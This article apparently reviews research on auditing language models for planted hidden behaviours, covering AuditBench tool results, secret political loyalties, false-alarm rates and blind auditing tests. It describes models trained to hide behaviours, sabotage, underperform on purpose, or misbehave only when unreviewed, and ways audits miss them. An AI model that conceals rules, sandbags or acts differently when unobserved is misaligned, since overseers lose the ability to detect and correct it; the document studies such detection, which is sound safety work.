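In the three best tools, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all on the target and gave the agent every reply. When the agent had to write its own prompts in the same formats, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

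Tools that read or altered the target's internal calculations did worse than the prompt generators. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, where five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on models with the milder training that had learned from example conversations, and lowered the success rate by almost 4 points on models with the stronger training.

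### Why success depended on the training

How the researchers planted and concealed a behaviour mattered nearly as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing it. The agent succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

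The best tool's 58 per cent success rate is also an average of very unequal results. It succeeded in 87 and 83 per cent of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. Because all four groups are the same size, its success rate on the other two must have averaged about 31 per cent. The difference is probably because the tool has the model continue pieces of text much like the documents the first two groups had learned from.

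Commercial developers train their chatbots largely on example answers, so the harder models may be a better guide to a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues take no position on this, because nobody knows which kind of training best represents a future commercial model. They also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise gradually, because a short burst of extra training tends to leave a recognisable mark.

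The agent often had evidence of the planted behaviour but still failed to identify it. Nudging a model towards honesty made it report faults it didn't have, and the agent then spent its time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the target about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat did, and half of them pursued ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, that were irrelevant to the planted behaviour. In another case, Petri's reports correctly described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of their tools.

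### Varied prompts and reworded prompts

The tools that did best in AuditBench changed much more than the wording of prompts. Their generated prompts covered different subjects and situations, and some had the target model write the user's side of the conversation. The results support asking a model about many different things in many different ways. The researchers didn't test paraphrase alone, so the results don't show whether it works.

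The generator gave the agent many more replies to read as well as more varied ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Without the generator, agents never used the text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available, so part of the improvement in the table may have come from making them use a tool they already had.

One planted behaviour allows something close to a persona test. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat. When a tool had the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. On the two versions with milder training against confession, the agent found the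 behaviour this way in 15 of 16 runs and 14 of 16 runs. A persona test can therefore expose such a rule, but only after something has suggested the right persona.

### The models loyal to Russia

The planted loyalty to Russia is the closest AuditBench behaviour to the rules that political auditors look for. The written results don't give a separate success rate for it. But in a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the behaviours that ordinary prompting often fails to bring out at all. When that happens, the agent has nothing to recognise.

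A later screening points the same way. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, needed models that clearly showed their planted behaviours, so that they could try out a detection method based on retraining. To find some, they screened 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than Llama 3.3 70B. They fixed two criteria in advance:

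- The behaviour had to appear in more than 50 per cent of replies to prompts written to trigger it.
- The gap between the model and an untouched Qwen3-14B had to be clear, with the lower end of its 95 per cent interval above 20 percentage points.

Seven of the 13 passed, including the model opposed to AI regulation. The model loyal to Russia failed.

This was easier than an audit, because the researchers knew each behaviour and could aim their prompts at it. A model can also fail the screen and still have a planted behaviour. For example, a subtle slant that appears in 30 per cent of policy answers would miss the 50 per cent mark. A lower mark would let more planted behaviours pass, but it would also make it easier to wrongly attribute one to a model that has none.

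The models trained to flatter users and to promote themselves also failed the screen, although Sheshadri and colleagues report that their agent reliably found both behaviours with ordinary chat. The difference in base models may fully explain this. But ordinary chatbots also flatter people, so an agent with ten guesses might well include flattery whatever model it was examining. AuditBench can't rule this out because the agent examined only its 56 models, all of which have a planted behaviour.

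### Three kinds of miss

A paraphrase test will miss a rule that applies identically in every wording. The AuditBench model that always flatters is a simple example. DeepSeek V4 Pro may be a real-world one, since it gives strongly pro-China answers in both Chinese and English. Only a comparison with another company's model, or with the same model's answers about another country, would reveal the slant.

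A rule with a narrow trigger is hard to find for a different reason. Including the trigger would change the answers a great deal, but nearly all prompts leave it out, and the rarer it is, the more prompts the auditor needs. Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their replies, along with five controls that never misbehaved. They tried ten kinds of probe meant to make a model reveal its behaviour, taking 100 replies from each model for each probe. None of the probes distinguished the two groups. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) similarly found that fixed prompts never revealed a planted loyalty to one politician unless the auditor already knew which politician it was.

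Training a model to answer consistently can create a third kind of miss, because the training may remove the inconsistency but leave the rule. Suppose a chatbot praises a government in 90 per cent of its answers to one wording and 50 per cent of its answers to another. A paraphrase test would flag the 40-point gap. If the developer then trains the model to treat both wordings alike, it may praise the government in 70 per cent of its answers to each. The model would then pass the test with the same average slant as before.

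This can happen unintentionally. Developers have good reasons to want steadier answers, and researchers already use consistency training against political slant, as in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). Such training can reduce slant if it makes the model treat opposing sides alike, but training only on rewordings of the same request does not push the model to favour any side less. An auditor who tests a model before and after the training should therefore compare its average position as well as its consistency.

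### What it takes to measure false alarms

To estimate a false alarm rate, researchers need models without a planted behaviour, and the auditor must not know which ones they are. The auditor must also be free to conclude that there is nothing to find. AuditBench meets neither condition. Its scoring also ignores wrong guesses, so a run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a complete success.

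In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) show how common false accusations can be. They trained small Llama models to prefer owls or the soft drink Fanta, but to mention this only when the subject came up. Two automated auditors, told to look for some kind of preference, then examined each model in 30 separate sessions.

| Auditor | Sessions that found owls | Sessions that found Fanta |
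|---|---|---|
| AuditBench's agent | 13% | 17% |
| Petri, adapted to look for preferences | 37% | 33% |

In about 25 per cent of sessions, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. An auditor who ran ten sessions and reported anything that came up even once would report this bias 94 per cent of the time. Counting how often each finding recurs would help, but perhaps not enough. Petri found Fanta in ten of its 30 sessions, and a false finding with a rate of 25 per cent would turn up in seven or eight of 30.

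The finding about nuclear energy may have some basis, because the original Llama model might lean that way. Running the same sessions on the original model would help to settle this. If it produced the same finding just as often, the auditor could discard the finding. Sheshadri and colleagues mention the same difficulty with their own models, which kept any odd behavior Llama already had.

An untouched model isn't always a fair comparison, however. After their first round of experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that an error in the data for the stronger training against confession had taught some models to continue past their own answer and invent the user's next message. The worst-affected model did this in 66.3 per cent of replies in one test. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran all the experiments, which brought the figure down to 0.6 per cent. An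 auditor could have told the faulty model from ordinary Llama without learning anything about the planted behaviour. The best clean model for comparison is therefore one that has had the same kind of extra training on harmless material.

### Tests that included clean models

Two blind tests did include clean models. They concerned misbehaviour rather than politics, but the problem for the auditor was the same.

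In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an auditor at Anthropic examined three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two that were not. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide their sabotage. With the help of an automated agent, the auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded damning examples from the other two, but these did not show up in the averages over about 2,100 test conversations.

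Both clean models had more general faults than Anthropic's released Claude models, so bad behaviour alone did not prove sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues say that finding the saboteurs would have been trivial if the clean models had behaved as well as the released ones.

The UK AI Security Institute's test went much worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two deliberately did worse on tests than they could, and the other three had harmless quirks meant to confuse the auditors. In the first round, the auditing team wrongly flagged all three harmless models and caught only one of the two that were deliberately underperforming.

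Neither test included enough models to give a usable rate. With no false alarms on two clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To be equally confident that the rate is below 5 per cent, an auditor would need to test 59 clean models and flag none of them.

### Telling known instructions apart

Researchers can create known cases much more easily with system prompts, because they don't have to train a new model each time. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) told a small open model to secretly wish the user harm but behave helpfully. The paper then removed every answer that looked at all suspicious and tried to distinguish the rest from the same model's answers without the secret instruction.

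The measure was the AUC, the chance that a set of answers written under the secret instruction gets a higher suspicion score than a set written without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, scored one answer at a time, and when Amram added up its scores over 30 answers, the AUC was 0.48. Amram's own method used the model's base version to compare how probable the answers were if the assistant secretly wished the user harm with how probable they were if it was an ordinary assistant. With 30 answers, its AUC was 0.94. If the scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, this method would catch about 71 per cent of the sets written under the secret instruction while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the others.

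This result is a problem for audits that rely on a judge model to read the answers, because the answers contained evidence that the judge couldn't detect. It also weakens the argument that answers alone can never reveal an instruction. But Amram's method only chooses between descriptions that the auditor supplies, so it can't find a rule that nobody has thought of. It also failed to tell two secret intentions apart when the model wrote only sequences of numbers.

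### A low error rate for the wrong question

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to a matched-pair audit with a stated error rate. The researchers had a language model suggest features that might affect decisions about job, loan and university applications. For each feature, they produced two versions of every application, one that emphasised the feature and one that removed or reduced it, and asked the model under test to decide on both. They looked for features that changed the model's decisions but were missing from its stated reasons.

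The statistical test uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. If the feature has no effect, the changes should be equally common in each direction. A correction for the number of features tried limits the chance of even one false finding in a run to 5 per cent. In one experiment with 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and usually didn't mention religion when its decision changed.

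That 5 per cent is only the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect. The risk of mistaking an inherited bias for a hidden policy could be far higher. The preference for minority religions, for example, may be real even if nobody at Anthropic chose it.

To measure the second risk, researchers would need models that are slanted but have no rule. Some already exist, such as the Llama model that Waight and colleagues trained on Chinese news. A fair trial of variation probes would give auditors a mix of slanted models, untouched models and models with a planted political rule, without telling them which was which. If the auditors reported a hidden policy in the news-trained model, that would be a false alarm, however large and consistent the model's slant was.
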